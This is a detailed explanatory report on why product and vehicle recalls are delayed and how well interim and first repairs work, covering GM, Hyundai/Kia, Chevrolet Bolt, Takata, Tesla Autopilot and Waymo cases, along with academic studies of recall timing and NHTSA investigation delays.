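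In August 2016, an employee of Hyundai's parent company in South Korea took internal documents to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* finds that colleagues had rebuffed the concerns this person raised inside the company. The documents helped NHTSA open recall queries into Hyundai and its affiliate Kia in May 2017, and NHTSA thinks it probably would not have learned some of the facts any other way. In the worst engine failures, broken parts punched through the engine block and the leaking oil caught fire.

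Hyundai disputed NHTSA's case and stated in both of its recall reports that no accidents or injuries had been attributed to the defect. Hyundai settled, so no court decided who was right. The November 2020 settlements covered more than 1.6 million vehicles and came to $140 million for Hyundai and $70 million for Kia.

### Household products

Delays over household goods often involve the regulator as well as the company. In *Safe at Home 2024*, Teresa Murray (2024) of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund gives two examples. In May 2021, a woman told CPSC that her PowerXL juicer had exploded and that a piece of metal had cut her stomach. The maker recalled 469,000 juicers in June 2023, after 261 complaints, 47 of them involving injuries. Also in May 2021, another person reported that a fire in an Ashley power sofa had put them in hospital. Ashley recalled about 253,000 pieces of furniture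 two years later, after at least six fires.

These dates show that CPSC can have a warning for two years before a recall follows. They don't prove that either company broke the 24-hour reporting rule, because a complaint to CPSC doesn't establish when the manufacturer learned of the danger. CPSC must normally give a company 15 days' notice before it publishes damaging information about a product, which gives the company time to sue. To avoid court, CPSC often negotiates, and Murray found that the talks can take from weeks to years.

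CPSC has begun to use publicity more aggressively. When a company refuses to recall a product, CPSC can warn the public about it by name. It issued at least 38 such warnings in 2023, up from 11 the year before. Commissioner Peter Feldman told Murray that companies used to treat a warning as "an empty threat" and are now more willing to negotiate. Feldman had campaigned for more warnings, so he is not a neutral source, but his account makes sense because a warning hurts sales at once, while a penalty may be years away.

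### What companies had to change

The settlements impose working rules as well as payments, and the rules reflect what regulators believe causes delay. Under the 2014 orders, neither GM nor Hyundai may postpone a recall meeting because it has not found the precise cause of a defect, a remedy, or a plan for carrying it out. This separates the decision whether to recall from the decision how to repair, which GM's staff had treated as one. The rule has no end date, although most of GM's other obligations lasted three years and most of Hyundai's lasted one.

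Other terms make it easier for people who notice a danger to reach people who can act on it. GM had to cut the steps before a recall decision, let its safety staff bring problems promptly to the deciding committee, and enforce a ban on retaliation against employees who report defects. In its new training, GM had to disavow the advice on wording in the 2008 slides. Hyundai let an American committee order US recalls without permission from Korea, and gave the committee's head direct access to the chief executive and the board.

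NHTSA also arranged to see problems before the companies had classified them. For a year, GM had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue GM's investigators were considering. It had to meet NHTSA each month to discuss new bulletins to dealers and frequent warranty claims. The warranty claims are probably more useful than the list, because a company that mistakes a danger for an inconvenience will leave it off the list, but customers will still bring in their cars. Within 120 days, both companies had to rehearse their new procedures with NHTSA on hypothetical defects.

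The later settlements required outside oversight. GM's criminal settlement required an independent monitor for three years, with access to staff and records, a phone line for anonymous tips, and a report to prosecutors at least every four months. The monitor had to check whether what GM learned from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls, but could not overrule individual recall decisions. Hyundai and Kia each had to pay for an auditor who answers directly to NHTSA and reviews how the company makes recall decisions. Hyundai also had to build a US test laboratory, and Kia had to create a US safety office under a chief safety officer, according to NHTSA's announcement.

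Hyundai's record is a reason for caution about these terms. It signed its first order in August 2014, but by June 2015 it was telling NHTSA that stalling engines were not a safety issue. The ban on waiting for a root cause did not help, because Hyundai was not waiting for one. Like GM, it had misclassified the problem. NHTSA did raise the engine problem with Hyundai while the order still required monthly meetings. If the subject came up there, the meetings did some good, but the order does not record how NHTSA first heard of it.

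### Do the penalties deter delay?

| Settlement | Amount | Per recalled US vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| GM, penalty to NHTSA (2014) | $35 million | $16 |
| GM, criminal settlement (2015) | $900 million | $411 |
| Hyundai and Kia, total agreed (2020) | $210 million | about $130 |
| Hyundai and Kia, cash collected | $81 million | about $50 |

In the GM case, a $35 million cap cut the maximum civil penalty by 99.8%. Without it, the law's limit of $7,000 per vehicle would have allowed a penalty of about $15.3 billion for 2.19 million vehicles. GM would have reached the cap with 5,000 cars, and more cars or longer delay could not have raised the penalty further. GM's revenue was then roughly $150 billion a year, so $35 million was about two hours' revenue, and the criminal settlement was about two days' revenue.

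The $210 million figure for Hyundai and Kia overstates the penalty for a different reason. The companies could spend $56 million of it on their own safety programmes, and they owe another $73 million only if they break the terms. The government had collected $81 million when NHTSA decided on the whistleblower's award, and it gave the whistleblower $24.3 million of that. The payments came in January 2021, more than five years after the first engine recall, and the managers who made the original decisions may have left their jobs by then.

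Officials presented the GM settlement as a warning to the whole industry. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* (2015), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said the price of deception and delay was high. Claims Journal's *GM to Pay $900M in Criminal Settlement Over Faulty Ignition Switches* (2015) reports that Toyota had paid more in a similar case, and that GM's shares rose 14 cents, to $31.27, before the market opened that day. The rise is only weak evidence that investors were not alarmed, since they had probably expected a settlement and may have feared a larger one.

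Prosecutors charged no individuals at GM. Congress has set no criminal penalty for failing to report a vehicle defect on time, so prosecutors had to charge the company with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. Consumer product law, however, allows prosecution for failing to report, and Murray's report covers the first criminal convictions under it. Personal liability may deter managers more than a payment that shareholders bear, but one early prosecution is too little evidence to measure the effect.

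Enforcement has also been uneven. *Hyundai-Kia's Billion Dollar Engine Problem that Broke the NHTSA Civil Penalty Barrier*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of NHTSA, counts ten consent orders worth more than $530 million in 2014 and 2015, then few meaningful penalties until the Hyundai and Kia settlements. A company that discovered a defect in 2018 could reasonably have thought it was unlikely to pay a penalty.

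Hyundai's second case is the most direct evidence against deterrence, because it came so soon after the company had paid the maximum penalty for the first. But it is only one company, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to recall the engines without the earlier penalty. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason not to hide a defect it recognises, but it has little effect on engineers who believe that a stalling car is only an annoyance. A large enough fine might still lead their employer to check that belief more carefully.

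GM responded faster to publicity than to any penalty. Its first recall, on 7 February 2014, left out the Saturn Ion and other models with the same switch. After heavy press criticism, GM added them on 25 February, a day before NHTSA opened its enforcement investigation and almost three months before the $35 million settlement.

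## How well do temporary and first repairs protect people?

Even when a company reports a defect on time, owners need a way to reduce the danger until a repair is ready, and the repair has to work. Recent recalls of electric cars and driverless taxis suggest that a temporary measure is most reliable when the company can apply it without the owner's help and when it keeps the product out of the dangerous situation altogether. The recalls also suggest that companies trust their first repair too soon.

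### What regulators accept before a repair exists

A company can open a recall before it has a permanent remedy. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this in 2026 because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps, and every affected car had the update by 20 April. NHTSA recorded these steps but told Waymo to add a description of the permanent remedy to its report.

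Private owners usually have to carry out the interim measure themselves. NHTSA's standard recall report has boxes for two warnings, "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside", and companies have several other options.

| Interim measure | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about the danger | GM's letters to Chevrolet Bolt owners, August 2021 | The owner reads it and believes it |
| "Park Outside" | Bolts whose batteries might catch fire | The owner has somewhere outdoors to park |
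| "Do Not Drive" | A car whose airbag might explode | The owner has another way to travel |
| A limit the owner sets | A 90% cap on charging the Bolt | The owner finds the setting and accepts a shorter range |
| A limit the company sets | Waymo keeping its cars off freeways | The company knows where the fault can appear |
| A temporary part | New Takata airbag inflators of the old design | The owner comes back for a second repair |
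| Priority for those most at risk | Takata replacements for hot, humid regions | The company knows who is most at risk and can reach them |

Interim measures can be burdensome for owners, as the Bolt recall shows. The recall summary in Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* lists five precautions: cap charging at 90%, charge more often, keep at least 70 miles of range in the battery, park outside after charging and avoid charging indoors overnight. In a car with a range of 240 miles, the two battery limits leave 146 miles for ordinary use. Someone whose only parking space is under a block of flats can't follow the parking advice.

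General Motors estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021) that 1% of the recalled cars were defective, so most of these owners were also protecting themselves against a fault their car did not have. The advice was still sensible because nobody could tell owners which cars were defective, but an owner who has charged a car safely for three years may well ignore it.

### Chevrolet Bolt: a final remedy that wasn't

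One of the first reports of a battery fire in a Bolt dates from March 2019. According to Reuters, GM opened a formal investigation in August 2020, when it had reports of 12 fires and had confirmed that at least five began in the battery. It then recalled about 51,000 cars. The fire risk arose when the battery was full or nearly full, so GM first limited charging, which reduced the risk without requiring anyone to know what was wrong inside the cells. Its next repair, which it called the final remedy, relied on software to detect a failing battery.

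On 2 July 2021, GM learned from a media report that a car with the final remedy had apparently caught fire. It learned of a second case on 13 July. GM told NHTSA that on 14 July it advised owners to park outdoors immediately after charging and not to leave their cars charging overnight. It gave this advice while still investigating both fires, which was a clear improvement on its handling of the ignition switch. But for 12 days after the first report, owners of repaired cars had no reason to think they were still in danger.

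On 23 July GM recalled the cars again and promised to replace defective battery modules, the blocks of cells that make up the battery. But this recall covered too few cars. GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* explains that the company had relied on data from its supplier, LG, which pointed to cells from a single plant in South Korea. Three days after filing the July recall, GM heard of another alleged battery fire. An incident outside the recalled group then led GM and LG to conclude that the defects were not confined to one plant, as NHTSA noted when it closed its investigation. On 21 August, GM extended the recall to newer Bolts.

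By then GM and LG had found the root cause. Chevrolet told owners that the fires came from two rare manufacturing defects in the same cell. Replacing the modules removes such cells from the car, but a charging cap or a warning system leaves them in place.

Even this repair depended on dealers doing it correctly. In June 2024, GM recalled 72 Bolts that had already been through the wider recall, because dealers might have installed the diagnostic software incorrectly, according to Justia. In October it recalled another 107 for a similar fault. Few cars were affected, but their owners had good reason to think the cars were safe.

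### Takata: a repair with an expiry date

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant deteriorated over years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a deteriorated inflator could burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Carmakers did not have enough safer inflators for all the affected cars, so they fitted some with new Takata inflators of the old design.

This was a reasonable temporary measure, because the propellant takes years to become dangerous and a new inflator was much safer than an old one. The new inflator would eventually deteriorate too, so the owner had to return for another. A company that uses such a part needs to keep track of who has one, and an owner who has already visited the garage may assume that the repair is finished.

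NHTSA also had carmakers repair cars in order of risk, with older cars in hot, humid places near the front of the queue. This works only if the company understands the fault well enough to rank people by danger. Carmakers could do so with Takata's fault because the risk depended on a car's age and climate. GM could not have ranked Bolt owners this way while it was still wrong about which factory's cells were defective.

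### Tesla Autopilot and the recall query

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes with Autopilot engaged and concluded that it gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with more warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention.

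On 25 April 2024, 135 days later, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate, according to NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*. NHTSA opens a recall query when it has evidence that a danger has continued after a recall. Investigators request the company's data, analyse the later incidents and may test repaired vehicles themselves. If they find the remedy inadequate, NHTSA can press for another recall or a wider one.

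In the Tesla query, the investigators began with 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. With two million cars on the road, some crashes were likely even after a good repair, and the count does not show how many the update prevented. NHTSA learned more from a laboratory test, in which it covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began.

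NHTSA had two other concerns about whether the remedy would stay in place. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. The developer of a hosted AI model could similarly loosen an emergency filter, perhaps for good reasons, and nobody outside the company would know unless it had to report the change.

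A more basic weakness of the remedy was that much of it consisted of warnings to drivers, when the defect was that drivers stopped paying attention. Fortune (2024) reports that the recall was meant to address whether Autopilot should operate at all on roads with intersections, and that Tesla's fix there was more warnings. Preventing Autopilot from engaging on those roads would have protected inattentive drivers too, though attentive drivers would have lost the use of it there.

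Drivers keep using the product while NHTSA investigates, which can take years. The agency opened a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A company that waits for the regulator's verdict before improving a doubtful repair could leave people exposed for years.

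### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every car, so it can avoid most of the problems that GM and Tesla had with owners. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | New driving software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on past a stopped bus because of the fault |
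| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's safety committee decides to issue an emergency update |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation of the school year from the school district in Austin, Texas |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 4 December | The district again asks Waymo to stop driving during school transport hours |
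| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is picking up pupils in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to interference between a rule against getting in the way of buses and new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. When a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. The recall update gave staying stopped a higher priority.

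Once Waymo had decided to act, it quickly updated every vehicle, finishing within 18 days of the committee's decision and 15 days before the company decided to call the update a recall. Carmakers usually make the repair last, but a company that controls every copy of its product can make the repair first and do the paperwork afterwards.

But the incidents continued. The district had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after a 5 November letter from Waymo reassuring the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the 1 December citation, which came two weeks after the last car was updated. Education Week (2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January.

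The incident of 12 January had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car correctly stopped for the bus, then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

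Waymo had repaired one way its vehicles illegally passed school buses, but there was at least one other. Its recall report defined the defect by its mechanism and attributed 12 citations to it, none later than 14 November. NHTSA defined the problem by its result, which included passing a bus at any time while the stop arm was out. Under NHTSA's definition, but not Waymo's, the December citation would count as evidence against the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the day after Waymo decided on the recall, NHTSA asked what part remote workers played in decisions to pass buses.

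### The district's request

The Austin school district asked Waymo for a cruder measure, which was to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Atlanta's schools made a similar request. Waymo refused, and an Austin district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

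This argument has some merit. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. If pausing Waymo's service sent its passengers into cars that pass buses more often than Waymo's do, children would be less safe. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers commit the offence before it decided on a recall.

The pause the district wanted could work before anyone had found the cause. It would have prevented the December and January incidents if they fell within the agreed hours, whether the mistake came from the software or from a remote worker. If school buses run for four hours a day, five days a week, the pause would cover 20 of the week's 168 hours, or about 12%, though some of those are busy hours for taxis. Waymo could have agreed to it for a month and ended it once the incidents stopped. The district had the better case, because a child could have died and the first incident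 after the completed update came within two weeks.

Nobody has reported a collision caused by the school bus fault. The January car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, so the system could detect it. These facts make Waymo's refusal easier to understand, but the company was relying on a fix that had been in every car for less than three weeks.

### Did the school bus fix fail?

NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

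Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the November update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year afterwards. Even if the update halved the rate of violations, most of the incidents could still have happened in the longer period after it. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The totals in the query are confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

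Waymo's claim has a similar gap. A citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that chooses to issue one, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if we also knew how many school buses the cars encountered.

If the improvements in March solved the problem, people were exposed for about six months, from 22 September 2025 until some time in March, even though Waymo had a fix in every car after eight weeks. If the query shows that violations continued, people were exposed for longer.

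### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo restricted its service twice after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six entries into construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. The company limited freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognise closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

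It began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Remote workers could also do more to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight construction-zone incidents between 1 October and 6 November (AiSeek, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company issued new recalls days later (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*,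 2026). Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

Waymo's freeway restriction was a good interim measure. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software, and passengers could still travel by city streets. The failures came after Waymo lifted the restriction. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to switch off a dangerous feature, such as a model's ability to run code, while leaving the rest of the service available. The developer then faces the harder decision of when to switch the feature back on.

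### What a completion rate measures

Regulators and companies usually judge a recall by its completion rate, which is the number of vehicles repaired divided by the number recalled. Carmakers report the figures to NHTSA every quarter. For privately owned products, the rate depends largely on whether owners make an appointment. For a fleet like Waymo's, it can reach 100% in days. Waymo repaired all 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall within 12 days, and all 3,871 in the June freeway recall within 13.

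The same kind of incident happened again after both repairs with perfect completion rates. A completion rate measures only how many repairs were installed, so it has to be combined with a measure of how often the repair works. A repair that reaches 70% of cars and works in 95% of them protects about two thirds of all cars. A repair that reaches every car but works in only half protects fewer, despite its higher completion rate.

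A completion rate also depends on how many cars are counted as recalled, and that number can change. GM filed its July 2021 Bolt recall for 50,413 cars, but the count in *NHTSA Recall #21V560000* is 57,414. If garages had repaired 45,000 cars, the completion rate would be 89% on the first figure and 78% on the second. When GM recalled Bolts it had already repaired, every car it had counted as complete became incomplete again.

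The rate also doesn't measure how many Bolt owners parked outdoors while they waited for new modules or software. When a repair takes a year or more to arrive, that number may matter more than the number of cars repaired.

### Why some fixes held

Tesla's recall for power steering failures went better than its Autopilot recall. In some 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could destroy components on a circuit board and cut the power steering. Tesla began sending out a software fix in October 2023 and made it a formal recall in February 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had fallen noticeably after the update, according to *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻.

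The steering fault had a specific physical cause, and the repair addressed it without asking drivers to behave differently. Autopilot's problem was a pattern of human behaviour that no single change could remove. Waymo's school bus and freeway faults fall between these two. Waymo could identify what had gone wrong in a given incident, but traffic produces many situations that lead to the same mistake. Jailbreaks of AI models resemble Waymo's faults more than the steering fault.

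Knowing a root cause therefore helps only if it is the whole cause. GM correctly suspected the batteries but was wrong about which factories had made the bad cells. Waymo correctly identified a fault in its software but had not dealt with the remote worker's part in the decision. Both companies could have treated their diagnoses as provisional and kept their interim measures in place while they looked for incidents that the diagnoses did not explain.

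These cases probably make first repairs look worse than they are, because NHTSA opens recall queries when it already suspects a problem and the press pays little attention to repairs that work. The cases are therefore better evidence of how repairs fail than of how often they fail.

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence that repairs had failed. A media report alerted GM to the first fire in a repaired Bolt, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded Waymo's violations. Internal checks are useful too, since Waymo's own monitoring caught the first school bus incident. But a company that has just announced a repair has an incentive, which a school district lacks, to explain away the next incident.

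A fix also needs enough time in normal use before the company can trust it. Waymo's July report on the freeway recall lists entries into closed freeway lanes on three days in a 38-day period. If such days came at random at that rate, a company would go ten days without an entry about 45% of the time even if its repair did nothing. The chance of seeing no entries would fall to 5% only after around 38 days of ordinary freeway driving. Because Waymo restricted its freeway service for part of that period, the true rate may have been higher and the necessary wait shorter. Even so, a month without entries in summer is weak evidence that the repair will work at roadworks that look different in October.

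## Why do companies delay recalls, and what does delay cost?

Companies delay recalls partly because they want to understand a fault before acting on it. This is the best-supported cause, because researchers have tested it in an experiment with managers. Studies of past recalls also link delay to severe defects, the stock-market penalty for being the first to recall and the make-up of company boards, but these are only correlations. NHTSA also adds delays. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, its main types of investigation ran at least a year past their targets on average.

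### When does a delay begin?

The measured length of a delay depends heavily on the starting date. General Motors reported its ignition switch defect five working days after deciding it existed. But that was about two and a half years after GM assigned an investigator to the airbag failures, and more than eight years after two safety executives found that a driver's knee could switch off a Chevrolet Cobalt. Researchers also have to choose a starting date, and often have to use whichever one is available.

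*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) measured the time from when a toy first went on sale to its recall, using 528 US toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. According to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, firms took about 750 days to recall toys that had not yet caused injury or damage, 150 days longer than for toys that had. The researchers suggest that firms may delay preventive recalls to protect their market value.

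This conclusion is doubtful because the count includes time when nobody knew about the fault. Suppose two toys go on sale on the same day. One injures a child after two months, and its maker stalls for another four months before recalling it. The other seems fine until a test two years after it went on sale reveals a loose magnet, and its maker recalls it within a week. By this measure, the company that stalled is much faster. Preventive recalls may look slow only because some faults take a long time to show up.

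*Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) collects several other dates for 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. It also uses a data set by Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), which records when each manufacturer became aware of the defect, according to its own recall report.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Main problem |
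|---|---|---|---|
| Toy goes on sale | Recall | About 750 days before any harm, 600 after | Includes time when nobody knew of the fault |
| NHTSA receives the first complaint | NHTSA opens an investigation | Median 567 days, mean 937 | A single complaint may be too vague to count as a warning |
| Carmaker becomes aware of the defect | Recall | Mean 579 days | The carmaker supplies the date |
| NHTSA opens an investigation | NHTSA closes it | Median 212 days, mean 320 | Leaves out everything before the investigation |
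| Recall | Carmaker notifies owners | Median 34 days, mean 26 | Some of the recorded dates look wrong |

These figures can't be added together because the periods overlap and come from different samples. The last step, which has a legal deadline, typically takes about a month, while carmakers took 19 months on average to go from awareness to a recall. Vehicle law sets no limit on most of that time. The 19-month average comes from recalls connected with NHTSA investigations, which probably take longer than usual.

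Damavandi and Astvansh report two different means for the same delay between first complaint and investigation, 937 days in their text and 1,735 days in their table. The table also gives an average of 471 linked complaints per investigation, although the average in their data file is only about 27. The table therefore probably includes each investigation once for every linked complaint, which gives investigations with many complaints far too much weight. The median of 567 days is more reliable.

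The awareness date comes closest to showing when a company knew of a problem, but the company has an incentive to report a late one. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, at least requires a specific date. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not, and that researchers want it to. NHTSA does require a chronology of events, from which a reader can work out when the company knew.

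Researchers studying food recalls measured delay from the first opportunity a manufacturer had to learn of the problem, so they didn't have to rely on the company's word (Food Safety News, *Study finds FDA data shows recall response time is affected by distance*, 2019). This is close to the CPSC's rule about what a firm should have known. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) examines a later period, from the defect report to the day owners learn that a solution is in place. During that period, owners depend on interim mitigation.

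### Waiting to understand the fault

*The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) describes an experiment with 167 managers from a large medical device company, later repeated with 614 online participants. The managers were less likely to recall a device if they did not understand the root cause of its defect (Becker's ASC, *Medical device managers less likely to issue recalls if physicians find defects*). They were also less likely to recall it if a physician could spot the defect before using it, because they thought patients would then be safer.

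This experiment is the most credible causal evidence on recall decisions because the researchers controlled which facts the managers saw. In real recalls, a defect with an unknown cause may also be rarer or more expensive to fix, so it is hard to tell which of these made the company hesitate. The experiment's main weakness is that the managers came from one company and faced no lawsuits or angry customers. It also measured their willingness to recall, so we can't use it to estimate how many days an unknown cause delays a recall.

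Studies of real recalls fit this explanation. Damavandi and Astvansh summarise a study by Ni and Huang (2018) of 1,251 vehicle recalls between 2000 and 2012. After discovering a defect, carmakers took longer to issue a recall when the defect was in the design, involved more models, came from a supplier or was brought to their attention by an outside report. Most of these factors probably make the cause harder to find. In the toy study, recalls for design flaws also took about 130 days longer than recalls for manufacturing faults. But announcing a design flaw means admitting a mistake, so a company may have understood the problem and been reluctant to disclose it.

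Companies have some reason to delay a permanent remedy until they have diagnosed the defect, since a wrong diagnosis led GM to recall too few Bolts in July 2021. But this does not justify withholding interim advice.

### Do companies act faster when the danger is greater?

Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017) studied 381 NHTSA investigations between 1999 and 2012, measuring how long the manufacturer took to recall after an investigation opened. According to Damavandi and Astvansh, the study found that manufacturers took longer when the possible harm was more severe. The effect was weaker for brands known for reliability and for those with many past recalls.

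Companies may hesitate to recall severe defects because admitting them invites lawsuits. But the longer delays for severe defects could also come from the date at which Eilert and colleagues started counting. Under NHTSA's more recent procedures, a complaint in the highest severity category is grounds for opening an investigation immediately. If NHTSA already acted sooner on severe defects in the years they studied, manufacturers would have had less time to investigate before the count began. Manufacturers would then look slower even if they recalled severe defects sooner after the first complaint.

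*Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022) examined 833 toy recalls by 445 firms between 1988 and 2018. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer for expensive toys, toys with design defects and firms that had conducted recalls before. Ni and Huang, by contrast, found that carmakers with more past recalls acted faster. The toy study measures time from first sale, so experienced firms may have taken longer only because their toys' faults took longer to appear. On this evidence, an AI developer can't assume that handling earlier incidents will make it faster in a serious one.

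### The penalty for going first

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee et al., 2022) analysed 3,117 vehicle recalls over 48 years and found that 73% occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first. The stock-market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for later ones.

Some bunching would happen by chance, since 3,117 recalls in 48 years is about one every 5.6 days. The researchers therefore used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. In its standard form, the expected rate of recalls at time *t* is

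λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θe^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, *t*ᵢ is the date of an earlier recall, θ is how much that recall raises the rate, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The sum includes all earlier recalls within the model's time period. If recalls did not influence one another, θ would be zero.

The model can show that recalls follow one another more closely than the background rate predicts, but not that companies were waiting for a rival to go first. Recalls may also cluster because several carmakers bought the same faulty part, or because one recall prompted others to check their own cars. The study also doesn't record when each company learned of its defect.

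Even if companies do wait for one another, this probably explains only a small part of the delay. Clusters of recalls were typically 16 days apart, so a company that wanted to announce its recall alongside others would seldom have to wait more than a few weeks. The average time from awareness to recall was 579 days.

A company may have a stronger reason to delay a recall when its product is new. *Before It's Too Late* models a profit-maximising manufacturer and finds that it will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, or when media coverage would do more damage to sales. Early in a product's life, most of its sales are presumably still to come. Car industry data support the model, but they can't show what any particular manager was thinking.

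Çolak and Bray (2016) used complaints about 49 car brands to estimate what makes manufacturers recall. Damavandi and Astvansh summarize the study as finding that manufacturers recalled to avoid further defect reports, not because they expected NHTSA to force them. The result depends on the assumptions of an economic model, but it fits the case of GM's switch, in which press criticism led GM to widen its recall before NHTSA had imposed any penalty.

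### Who makes the decision?

Company executives usually decide whether and when to recall a medical device, and the FDA relies on them to start the process (Gies College of Business, 2023). The speed of a recall may therefore depend on who is in charge.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,271 medical product recalls between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board announced high-severity recalls 28 days, or 35%, sooner than those with all-male boards, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products*. These figures imply that they took about 52 days rather than 80. *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) adds that severe recalls were faster only when the board had at least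 two female directors.

The study compared each company with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between companies, such as a long-standing culture of caution, as an explanation. But a company that appoints a second woman to its board may also be replacing its chief executive or reforming its safety department, and the comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happen together. The study is better evidence than a simple comparison between companies, but weaker than the experiment with device managers.

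Where the decision-makers work may also affect how quickly a company recalls a product. Majid and Bapuji (2018, summarised in Damavandi and Astvansh) found that carmakers with headquarters outside the United States took longer to recall cars there. But the study measured this time from the date of manufacture, so the difference could reflect how soon the faults appeared.

### NHTSA's own delays

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that 26 of 27 NHTSA investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 missed their timeliness targets (*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety*, 2023).

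| Type of investigation | Target | Average time open |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation, which asks the manufacturer for information | 120 days | 617 days |
| Engineering analysis, which tests vehicles | 365 days | 1,001 days |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days |

Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages will be higher. In a smaller sample from 2021, preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, but half of the eight investigations were also unfinished. Preliminary evaluations averaged 203 days in Damavandi and Astvansh's data. Their figure covers only closed investigations and goes back to 2009, when NHTSA was closing cases faster.

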